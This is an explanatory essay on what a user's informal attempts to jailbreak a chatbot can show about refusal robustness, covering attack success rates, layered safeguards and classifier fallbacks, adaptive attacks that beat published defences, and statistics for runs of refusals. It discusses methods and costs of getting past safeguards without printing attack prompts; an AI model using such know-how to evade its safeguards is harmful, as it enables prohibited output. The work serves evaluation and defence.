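# What informal user probing can and cannot show about a model's refusal robustness

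## What a short test of a model's refusals is testing

AI companies train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or help making weapons, and add other safeguards to block such output. Refusal robustness is how well a model and its safeguards keep withholding prohibited output when someone tries to obtain it. Companies and research groups measure it with large test suites and teams of practised attackers. Many other people judge it by informal probing, in which one person makes a short, unplanned attempt to get a model to produce something it should refuse.

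A user might spend half an hour asking a chatbot for working ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The user asks outright, then rewords the request, changes the stated purpose, and claims a professional reason. The model refuses all twenty versions, and the user concludes that it is safe.

In that half hour, the user made twenty attempts at one request. The request is the prohibited thing the user wants, however it is worded, which here was ransomware. An attempt is one prompt or conversation the user sends to get it. Any version that worked would have been a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. The evaluator is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. Here the user was the evaluator and judged success by reading the replies.

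Researchers usually summarise such tests with an attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which an attack succeeds, in the evaluator's judgement, within a stated number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a fraction of goals, where a goal counts as met if any one of the allowed responses passes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed. If a user tries one request twenty times in half an hour and the model refuses every time, the ASR is 0 out of 1, not 0 out of 20. The test provides no evidence about the other things the model should refuse.

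Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most requests in an area of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing the leading companies' models, Davies compares the universal kind to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information, as opposed to a model writing something toxic once. Each study sets its own threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

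### Where a refusal comes from

In a commercial product, several systems can produce a refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers around its model Claude Fable 5. The model is trained to decline dangerous requests. Safeguard classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems, screen the exchange and can block it. Usage is later analyzed for patterns of misuse, but a person reading replies in a chat window will never see that layer at work.

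Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that truly harmful ones are less likely to get past them. It calls this a safety margin. Because of the margin, a refusal may show only that the topic sounded like cybersecurity, and a user who gets past the classifiers may have obtained only harmless help within the margin.

A model's chat app and its API, the interface other software uses to send it prompts, can also handle the same prompt differently. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Through the API, the same flag produced an outright refusal. A tester who doesn't notice the switch can attribute Opus 4.8's answer to Fable 5. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* adds that another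 Claude model will usually answer a request that a classifier has declined, so a refusal of this kind is evidence about only one configuration of one product.

It is harder to say how large such differences are in general. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both their web versions and their APIs in October 2025. One AI judge classified 18% of the web versions' answers as moderated, compared with 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. The exact gaps deserve little weight because the judges agreed poorly about what counted as moderation and the team collected only one answer per statement and route. The team's own classifier gave much higher rates, but the web rate was again higher, at 82% compared with 58% for the APIs.

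Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, made a better-controlled comparison of apps and APIs for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though they tested general abilities, social bias and flattery instead of refusals. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. They then tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the API by adding publicly circulated versions of the system prompts, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's message. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. If outside researchers cannot reproduce the app's behaviour through the API, a casual user has no good grounds for assuming that a model that refuses twenty requests in one would refuse all twenty in the other.

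Chance also affects the result. A language model normally picks each piece of its answer by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can get different answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, each under twenty sampling settings, with no jailbreak applied. On 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, an AI judge's verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Some of that is noise in the judging, and some changes were only from refusal to partial help. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, which suggests that answers vary most where it is less clear what the model should refuse. A plain request for ransomware may well get more consistent answers than the average prompt in the study, but a single refusal is still only one sample of the model's possible answers.

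### Four claims the test might have to support

"The model is safe" could mean at least four things:

1. The model rarely fails in ordinary use.
2. The model will go on refusing this request however many times someone repeats it.
3. No working jailbreak exists.
4. Finding a jailbreak would cost a determined attacker a lot.

The half hour of testing provides much more evidence about some of these than about others. Estimating failure in ordinary use requires a sample of that use. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which requests matter and in what proportions, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The ransomware user chose one request because it was alarming. Most people never ask for ransomware, and the failures they encounter may well involve milder, more ambiguous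 requests, like those on which Larsen's models were inconsistent.

Whether a model keeps refusing the same request is a narrower question, which a user could test directly by sending one prompt many times. The user in the example instead sent twenty different prompts once each, which can miss failures that appear only with repetition. In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. With one answer per request, none of their three evaluators recorded a success. With 100 answers per request, the evaluator that checked for specific and convincing content found at least one success on half of the requests. In an informal manual check, the figure was nearer 42%. The model is old and weak by current standards, so we can infer little from the rate about current commercial products, but the gap between one answer and a hundred is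 why this claim is separate from the others.

The existing evidence that any given model has some working jailbreak is so strong that a user's own test adds little to it. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and wrote in a June 2026 statement that every safeguard in use in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that elicit some information in specific circumstances. A company has reasons to lower expectations of its own product, but outside testers have reported much the same. The summary of Davies's talk gives a 100% success rate across the frontier models tested, even as the attacks became much harder to build. It is therefore sensible to assume that some narrow jailbreak exists for whatever model the user is testing. It is less clear whether a universal one exists, and a single request cannot test for that.

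That leaves cost, which is probably what a careful person means by calling a model well protected. It can be measured, at least for a defined method of attack. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by its own random search cost about $58. It found none for the two strongest models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker would likely need to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists. The ransomware user's only evidence about cost is that one person, with whatever skill that person had, did not succeed in half an hour.

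A failed attempt to get past a model's refusals may partly reflect the tester's skill. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models play the attacker in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. These attackers were programs imitating human methods, so applying the results to people is an extrapolation.

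### Why one success outweighs many refusals

If the twentieth version had worked instead, the user would know that this model, in this product, can produce the prohibited output, however many times it had refused before. Chouldechova and colleagues use the phrase "existence proof" for this kind of testing, which finds valuable examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common it is. Twenty refusals cannot show that the model is unable to produce the output, because they are evidence only about the kinds of attempt the user made.

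A run of refusals may also be weaker evidence than its length suggests. If a classifier recognises ransomware as a topic, twenty rewordings can set off the same detector twenty times, so the user has in effect repeated one test. The usual arithmetic for a run of refusals assumes that the attempts are independent, which these would not be.

A user has found a refusal failure only if the response delivers what was asked for and the request was actually prohibited. Evaluators often misjudge the first condition, and the second fails more often than one might expect, even in published research. Chouldechova and colleagues re-read ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities from a large jailbreak study. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A user who gets an answer to an allowed question hasn't found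 a refusal failure.

As Nguyen and colleagues note, a real success demonstrates a vulnerability but does not establish how consistently the attack works across requests and models or how much effort it takes. It also does not establish harm. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity scores how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. One of its hypothetical examples is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

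### Fixed attacks and attackers who adjust

The kind of attempt matters as much as the number. A static attack is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the model's answers. In an adaptive attack, which Timm and colleagues call "dynamic", the attacker repeatedly queries the model, looks at the result and changes the next attempt accordingly. Timm and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the attack uses feedback, so they count an attack as static if a program rewrites a prompt once without seeing the model's reply, or sends a scripted follow-up regardless of what the model answered.

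Static tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks tuned to each one. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. One of the twelve, Spotlighting, protects against instructions that a third party hides in material the model reads, a problem closely related to jailbreaking. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Because the study assumed an attacker with ample computing power and tested whether each defence could be beaten, however hard that was, its results are much stronger evidence about whether jailbreaks exist than about how much effort they take.

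Feedback also makes an attacker's search very different from a random sample of use. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. Someone guessing blindly needs about 5,000 tries on average, but someone who can feel each dial catch needs at most 40. A model's replies are a much noisier signal, but a reply that is slightly less firm than the last still shows the attacker which way to go. The attacker keeps what helped, drops the rest and stops at the first success. An attacker can therefore find a failure too rare to show up in a large sample of ordinary conversations.

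The ransomware user's search was also guided to some extent, since each refusal presumably influenced the next wording, but twenty steps is a very short search. Nasr and colleagues describe a published automated attack that uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune one short string of text.

Attackers can also build on published material. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's test used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which a person could find with about fifteen minutes of searching. Half an hour spent inventing twenty wordings from scratch may therefore be an easier test for the model than half an hour that begins with fifteen minutes of reading those sources.

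## Twenty refusals in a row: what the statistics allow

The user who asked for ransomware twenty times and got twenty refusals has what statisticians call a zero numerator, meaning no failures in a known number of tries. Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has gone well for every patient so far and they want to know how risky it could still be. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the risk, and it works for refusals too, as long as the attempts are independent and resemble those the user is worried about.

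### How often the model might still fail

Let p be the probability that the safeguards fail on a single attempt and the model produces the ransomware. Suppose for now that p is the same for every attempt and that attempts are independent. The model then refuses one attempt with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

If the model gave way to 30% of such attempts, the probability of twenty refusals in a row would be 0.7^20, or about one in 1,250. The user can reasonably dismiss that possibility. If the model gave way to 5% of them, the probability would be 0.95^20, or 36%, and a run of twenty refusals would be unremarkable. Statisticians usually draw the line where the observed result would have a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

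p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After twenty refusals in a row, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 13.9%. If the true rate were any higher, a run of twenty refusals would happen less than one time in twenty.

For larger n, the bound is about 3/n. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, but only for more than 30 patients. For n = 20, the rule gives a bound that is slightly too high.

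| Refusals in a row | Exact 95% bound on p | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

A bound ten times lower requires roughly ten times as many attempts. At the user's pace of twenty in half an hour, 300 attempts would take seven and a half hours.

The user's twenty wordings surely differed in their chance of working, but the bound still holds for their average chance if the attempts were independent. For any given average, twenty straight refusals are most likely when all the chances are equal, so unequal chances only make the bound more cautious. However, the average covers wordings of only one request, and success rates can differ a lot between requests.

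The 13.9% figure is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result, not an estimate of the model's actual rate, which may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when used in further calculations. A user who took 13.9% as the actual rate would expect about fourteen of the next hundred attempts to succeed, even though none of the first twenty did.

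### Which models the user can tell apart

The bound doesn't distinguish between rates below 13.9%, but we can see which models the user can tell apart by comparing how likely each is to produce the result. A model that refuses 99% of such attempts would produce twenty refusals in a row 82% of the time, compared with 0.08% for a model that refuses 70%. The result is therefore about 1,000 times as likely with the stronger model.

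Under Bayes' rule, the user multiplies that ratio by the odds they would have given before the test. If they started out thinking the weak model was ten times as likely as the strong one, then after half an hour of testing they should think the strong one is about 100 times as likely as the weak one.

Twenty refusals in a row are nearly useless for telling a model that refuses 99.9% of attempts from one that refuses 98%. The better model produces such a run 98% of the time and the worse one 67% of the time, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. A user who started at even odds would end up about 60% confident of having the better model. Yet the difference matters a great deal when someone keeps trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the better model would comply at least once about 10% of the time, and the worse one about 87% of the time. It would take about 156 refusals in a row to favour the better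 model by 20 to 1.

Twenty refusals in a row can rule out a very weak model but cannot distinguish a good one from a very good one. Users testing the same model can also reach different conclusions. If 1,000 people each made twenty independent attempts on the model that refuses 99.9% of the time, about twenty of them would succeed at least once, and the other 980 would get twenty refusals, as the ransomware user did.

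A fuller Bayesian calculation covers every possible value of p instead of just two. It requires a prior, meaning how plausible the user found each value before the test. If the user considered all values from 0 to 100% equally plausible, then after n refusals in a row, the probability that the next attempt is also refused is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the ransomware user that is 21/22, which leaves a 4.5% chance of success on the next attempt. With this prior, the chance that at least one of the next 21 attempts will succeed is 50%. Littlewood and Strigini derived a similar result for running time in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). If software has run for some number of hours without failing, an observer with no other information should give it an even chance of lasting that long again.

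Treating all values as equally plausible is only one way to represent ignorance. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives a 2.4% chance of success on the next attempt, about half what the equal-plausibility assumption gives. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice, and recommends using what one already knows. Suppose earlier tests of similar models had led the user to expect one success in 100 attempts, with about as much confidence as 100 attempts would justify. Twenty refusals would then lower the estimate only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 120.

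### When twenty attempts count for three

If one topic filter stopped all twenty prompts, they were not independent attempts. Survey researchers have a standard correction for samples whose members resemble one another. If every pair of attempts has correlation ρ, where 0 means that their results are unrelated and 1 means that they always come out the same, then n attempts carry about as much information as

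n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty attempts count for 20/6.7, or roughly three. Three refusals give a 95% bound of about 63%.

This is an approximation, and the correlation of 0.3 is only illustrative. The correction is designed for the uncertainty of an average, so applying it to a run with no failures goes beyond its intended use. A more complete model lets p vary between sessions according to a beta distribution. With the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 46%. Both bounds are more than three times as high as the bound for independent attempts.

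Sending more prompts of the same kind would barely help, because at a correlation of 0.3, any number of prompts is equivalent to at most 3.3 independent attempts. With three attempts' worth of information, the Bayesian odds favouring the 99% model over the 70% model fall from about 1,000 to 1 to about 3 to 1. So even the modest conclusion that the model is not grossly weak depends on the user having tried prompts that could succeed or fail for different reasons.

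A very long run of refusals can be a reason for doubt. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2023) calculated how much confidence a run of tests without failure can justify for an assessor who suspects the results may be correlated. They used the most pessimistic prior consistent with what the assessor was willing to state. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Confidence in that second claim rises at first, then falls as more tests pass. Even very reliable software should fail eventually, so a long enough run of passes suggests that the tests are too easy or that the person checking them is missing failures.

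Similarly, suppose a chatbot user is considering two explanations for the refusals. Either the model gives way to one independent attempt in 1,000, or a filter catches everything this user thinks of writing, though it might not catch other people's attempts. Twenty refusals fit both explanations almost equally well. After 2,000 refusals in a row, the evidence favours the filter by about 7 to 1, because the first explanation gives only a 14% chance of that many refusals without a success.

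The effect depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. In Salako and Zhao's example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, the assessor thinks it quite likely that the software has no faults, so further passes do not lower confidence. That starting belief would be hard to defend for a chatbot, because skilled testers reliably find jailbreaks.

Assuming independence is just as risky when someone reasons about several safeguards together. If a model's training misses one attack in 100 and a separate classifier also misses one in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both, provided the misses are independent. If the prompts that get past the model also tend to get past its classifier, the two together could miss close to one in 100. Engineers once hoped to build extremely reliable software by relying on independent failures, with separate teams writing versions of the same program and the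 system taking a majority vote of their outputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) discusses an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

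### Why testing alone cannot show a very low failure rate

Suppose a company wanted to show that its model gives way to at most one attempt in a million. By the rule of three, it would need to see three million refusals in a row.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, when Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. They started from the same formula as for the refusals, in which the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A single copy that just met the requirement would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

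Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian analysis. When a test is short compared with the claim, nearly all of an assessor's final confidence comes from what they believed beforehand. In their example, the assessor has time for 1,000 hours of testing and wants to claim an even chance that the software will run for a million hours without failing. The assessor can reach that conclusion only by essentially believing it before the test. A user who decides after half an hour that a chatbot almost never gives way is in much the same position. Half an hour of probing doesn't justify "almost never", though there may be other good grounds for it, such as published tests by skilled attackers.

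Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a program can send them prompts very quickly. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing becomes feasible when a system rarely receives inputs in real use but engineers can test it quickly. In their calculation, a system that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second per test would take only 16 days to test. A large AI company could likewise realistically send three million prompts.

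More computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and wrote that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that other doubts had become more important, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the judging of the results. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. For a chatbot, the main doubt about three million automated prompts would be whether they resemble what attackers will send.

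### Whose attempts the twenty represent

In reliability engineering, a system's operational profile is the mix of inputs it receives in real use and how often each occurs. A failure rate applies only to a particular profile. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. To predict how often software will fail in use, engineers therefore have to test it on inputs that are statistically representative of that use.

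The ransomware user's prompts are a sample of what one person thought of in half an hour. The 13.9% bound applies only to more prompts of that kind, not to prompts from determined attackers or ordinary use.

An adversary also makes the profile unstable by looking for prompts that the model fails on and then sending those. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users would almost never encounter such a fault, but someone who has learned which input triggers it can make the system fail nearly every time.

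If statisticians know how the profile will change, they can correct for it. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives Bayesian formulas that combine the test results with a prior and a description of the inputs, so an assessor can adjust the estimate when that description changes. But nobody has a reliable description of attackers' inputs. Suppose half of an attacker's attempts are rewordings like the user's and half use a method the user never tried. The twenty refusals limit the failure rate on the rewordings to 13.9% but set no limit on the other method, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 57%. If the attacker uses only the new method, it could be 100%.

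The user could spread the twenty attempts more widely, making four plain requests, four with a fictional setting, four with a professional reason, four in other languages and four split over several messages. Software engineers call this partition testing, in which the tester divides all possible inputs into classes and samples each one. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) points out that this works perfectly only if all the inputs in a class behave alike. In practice, most classes contain some inputs that cause failures and some that don't. Four refusals in a class give a 95% upper bound of 53% on its failure rate, so the user would know very little about any of the five. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that passing a few such tests, however cleverly chosen, does not add to confidence in a program.

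Hamlet and Taylor trace this to a conflict between looking for failures, which calls for unusual inputs, and measuring reliability, which calls for typical ones. A search that finds no failures is therefore a poor measurement of reliability. They think partition testing can be very useful for finding failures, especially if the tester builds narrow classes around specific suspicions, and they consider it the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures. On that view, a user hoping to find a jailbreak should try five approaches instead of rewording one request twenty times.

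They also warn that once developers have fixed the faults that certain tests exposed, passing those tests means little. Likewise, a user who tries last year's published jailbreaks and gets only refusals may have learned mainly that the company has already fixed those particular jailbreaks.

Attackers typically use peculiar inputs, so a user's search for failures is partly representative of real attacks, but then it makes more sense to count attackers than prompts. The user is one person from the population of people who might attack the model, and one unsuccessful person gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 95% on the share who would succeed. If sixty people chosen at random from that population each tried for half an hour and none succeeded, the bound on the share who would succeed in half an hour would be about 5%. That would be much more useful, and one can calculate bounds per hour of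 testing in a similar way.

### Estimating what nobody has found yet

So far, the calculations have used only the number of attempts and how they ended. A tester who also records what kind of result each one produced can estimate how much remains undiscovered. The method comes from wartime codebreaking. As The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, Alan Turing and I. J. Good were working on the German navy's Enigma cipher when they devised a way to estimate the probability of events that had never yet occurred. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

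(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

where n is the number of observations so far. To see why this is reasonable, imagine removing one observation at random and checking whether its kind appears anywhere else in the sample. It doesn't if that kind appeared exactly once. The estimate is therefore the share of observations that would have been new if they had come last.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this to fuzzing, in which one program tests another by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to expose bugs. Böhme compares this to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest. If many of the species in the catch appear only once, the ecologist has probably missed many more. In fuzzing, each input is an insect, and its species is whatever the program does with it, such as the path it takes through the code.

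This gives an estimate of the remaining risk even when the fuzzer has found no security flaws. If exposing a flaw would count as a new species, the next input is no more likely to expose one than to find a new species. Lee and Böhme (2026) use the same reasoning in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, with newly reached code in place of new species. To test the approach, Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, even though this fuzzer uses the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones.

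The ransomware user could do the same with the model's replies. Suppose fourteen of the twenty were an identical block message, five were refusals with advice on protecting files, and one described in outline how ransomware works but gave no code. Only one kind of reply appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next reply will be of a new kind is 1/20, or 5%. Working ransomware would be a new kind of reply, so 5% is also a rough ceiling on the chance that the next similar attempt will succeed. This ceiling is very rough, because if the one unusual reply had been another block message, the estimate would have been zero, which is not credible after only twenty attempts.

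The method is more informative for a larger collection of successful attacks. Imagine that a company has gathered 40 successful jailbreaks from outside testers and sorted them by kind, with these invented results:

| Kind of attack | Number of successes |
|---|---|
| Fictional setting | 15 |
| Claimed professional reason | 11 |
| Request split over several messages | 6 |
| Request in another language | 3 |
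| Five other kinds, one success each | 5 |

Five kinds appear exactly once, so if the testers carry on as before, the estimated chance that their next success will be of a kind the company has not seen is 5/40, or 12.5%. That is a good reason to keep testing, and the company could watch whether the figure falls as more results come in.

The estimate depends heavily on how the company sorts the attacks. If it counts three of the five unusual kinds as variants of one method, only two kinds appear exactly once and the estimate drops to 5%, though the model is no safer. Copying can also make the estimate too low. When one tester publishes a new method and nine others repeat it, a kind that would have appeared once appears ten times, and the company's list looks more complete than it is.

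A more serious limitation is that the estimate covers only what the same testers would find by continuing in the same way. Böhme restricts the approach to behaviours that a given fuzzer could reach. An attacker with a new automated method, or with inside knowledge of the classifiers, may be able to reach behaviours that the testers never would, and the number of those cannot be estimated from a count of the testers' successes. The 12.5% also doesn't measure severity, since the next new kind of attack might unlock a single request or be a universal jailbreak.

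## What unscripted testers find in ordinary software in ninety minutes

Nobody has a complete list of the ways to jailbreak a chatbot, so we can't say what share of them one person would find in an afternoon of probing. Researchers can get closer to an answer with ordinary software by planting faults in a program and counting how many of these, and of the real faults they already know about, each tester finds. Several experiments have done this for exploratory testing, in which testers design their tests while running them. Like the ransomware user, an exploratory tester chooses each attempt based on the last result. The usual alternative is scripted testing, in which testers follow written test cases that give the steps to take and the result to expect.

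### Three studies of one text editor

Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius published the earliest of these experiments in 2007. *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing* (Itkonen, 2011) describes how 79 software engineering students tested jEdit, an open-source text editor. Each student worked alone in two 90-minute sessions, testing a different group of features each time. In one session they explored freely, and in the other they followed test cases they had spent an average of seven hours writing. They found an average of 7.0 defects when exploring and 6.4 when following test cases, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

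Each student missed most of the defects. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) reports 48 known defects in one group of features, 24 of them planted. Students who explored those features found 7.8 on average, or 16%. The standard deviation was 2.5, so about two-thirds of the students probably found between 5 and 10, and even a student who found 10 missed nearly four-fifths of the known defects. In the other group of features, the students who explored them found 44 different defects together, but only 6.3 each on average.

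The 16% is also the average chance that one student would find any particular defect on the list. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a program contains one specific defect of this kind, and a tester doesn't find it in a 90-minute session, that estimate should fall only to about 46%.

Other researchers have reported higher shares. *More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) gives averages of 36 to 48% for people testing small programs and 18 to 73% for people inspecting software for usability problems. Most of these averages are below half. That general pattern matters more than the exact figure for jEdit, because the percentages depend on the size of the program and on how thoroughly the researchers compiled their own list.

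Many of the students in 2007 complained that they had too little time, so Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated the experiment with 51 students from the following year's course. They removed the time limit and halved the number of features each student had to cover with each approach. On average, students found 5.5 defects in 4.6 hours of exploring and 6.1 defects in 5.4 hours of testing with test cases, which took another 14 hours to write. The difference in defects was again small enough to be chance. Using both approaches, each student covered all the features, which together had 48 known defects, and found about 11.5 of them, or 24%, in roughly ten hours of testing.

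Students who spent longer exploring did not tend to find more defects. Their reported times ranged from one to thirteen hours, and the correlation between hours and defects found was 0.03, compared with 0.45 for testing with test cases. These times may be inaccurate because the students reported them themselves, and some may have taken longer because they were struggling, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless in exploratory testing. But it does suggest that the time spent on an unscripted test is a poor measure of how thorough it was.

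The third study, *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014), reports four experiments on jEdit with 46 students and 24 industry practitioners. Each person took part in one 90-minute session, with 35 people exploring and 35 writing and following test cases. This time the gap was large, with explorers finding 8.3 defects on average and scripted testers 1.8. The 2007 explorers had jointly found 44 defects in the same features, so the average explorer here found at most 19% of the defects present. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 3 defects.

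The table lists results for exploratory testing first and scripted testing second. Because the tested features differed, comparisons within a column are more meaningful than comparisons across columns.

| Exploratory / scripted | 2007 experiment | Replication without time limit | Students and practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found per person | 7.0 / 6.4 | 5.5 / 6.1 | 8.3 / 1.8 |
| Share of finds that were severe or critical | 37% / 42% | 40% / 39% | 45% / 26% |
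| Share of finds that needed two or more inputs or actions in combination | 20% / 18% | 46% / 51% | 35% / 21% |
| False reports per person | 1.0 / 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 1.3 |

In the first two studies, explorers and scripted testers found similar kinds of defects. In the third, clearly larger shares of the explorers' finds were serious or complicated. Defects that took three or more inputs or actions to trigger made up only 4 to 10% of what explorers found across the studies. Short sessions may miss such defects, or the program may have had few of them. The studies don't report how many of all the known defects were that hard to trigger, so we can't tell which.

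A false report was one that duplicated an earlier report, made no sense, or described a defect that didn't exist. Scripted testers made significantly more of these in the first two studies. Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that people following a test case report every mismatch with the expected result without thinking about its cause. The third study's figures are less reliable because Afzal and colleagues give a total of 27 false reports for the explorers, but their separate counts for students and practitioners add up to 44, the same as for the scripted testers.

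### What the ninety minutes had to include

The studies' results on effectiveness differ mainly because the 90 minutes covered different work. In the 2007 experiment, the students wrote their test cases before the session, so they had the full 90 minutes to run them. Afzal and colleagues gave both groups 90 minutes for everything, so anyone using test cases had to write and run them in that time. Writing them had taken seven hours in the 2007 experiment.

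The scores on the features common to both studies fit this explanation. Unscripted testers found 6.3 defects in 2007 and 8.3 in the later study, while scripted testers found 5.4 and then 1.8. The gap widened mostly because the scripted testers ran out of time. In the replication, where nobody had a deadline within the session, the scripted testers did slightly better. Together, the experiments suggest that unscripted testers find about as many defects as scripted ones in the same testing time, and many more if the time spent writing the script counts too.

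That saving in preparation time matters less for AI models. A student's test cases were used in one session, but a company can write a thousand test prompts once and have a program send them to every new model it trains, so the preparation time per test becomes small. Itkonen and Mäntylä acknowledge that prepared tests have other advantages that their experiment did not measure, such as repeatability and a record of what the tester covered. The ransomware user has neither, unless they kept the whole conversation and can say which kinds of approach they left out.

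### Bolton's objections

Michael Bolton, a consultant who teaches exploratory testing, criticised the 2007 experiment in Developsense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*. He thought the study had too many problems for him to claim a fivefold win for his approach, though he told a reader he would have loved to.

He considered the treatment of preparation time the most serious flaw. The 2007 paper called the two approaches equally efficient at finding defects, although one took 90 minutes and the other 8.5 hours, and it mentioned the extra seven hours only on its eighth page. Later work supports his criticism. When Itkonen and Mäntylä reanalysed the original data with preparation time included, explorers found 1.6 more defects per hour, a large and statistically clear difference.

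Bolton also objected that the testers were novices, since 63 of the 79 had no testing experience. He wrote that novice jugglers would probably drop about as many balls as knives, so comparing the two would show little about juggling. Afzal and colleagues provide a partial test, because their practitioners averaged about four years of testing experience. Among those who explored, practitioners found 10.0 defects on average and students 7.5. The gap is sizeable but not statistically significant, with only 12 practitioners exploring. The students were also among the better performers on their course, and everyone knew how a text editor should behave. Bolton may be right that skilled explorers do considerably better than novices, especially with less familiar software, but these numbers don't establish it.

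Bolton was at least partly wrong about training. He noted that the 2007 paper mentioned no instruction in exploratory methods, but Itkonen and Mäntylä later explained that the students had learned about the approach beforehand, and that the replication, which used the same training, included a 90-minute lecture on it. One lecture is still far from the practised skill Bolton had in mind.

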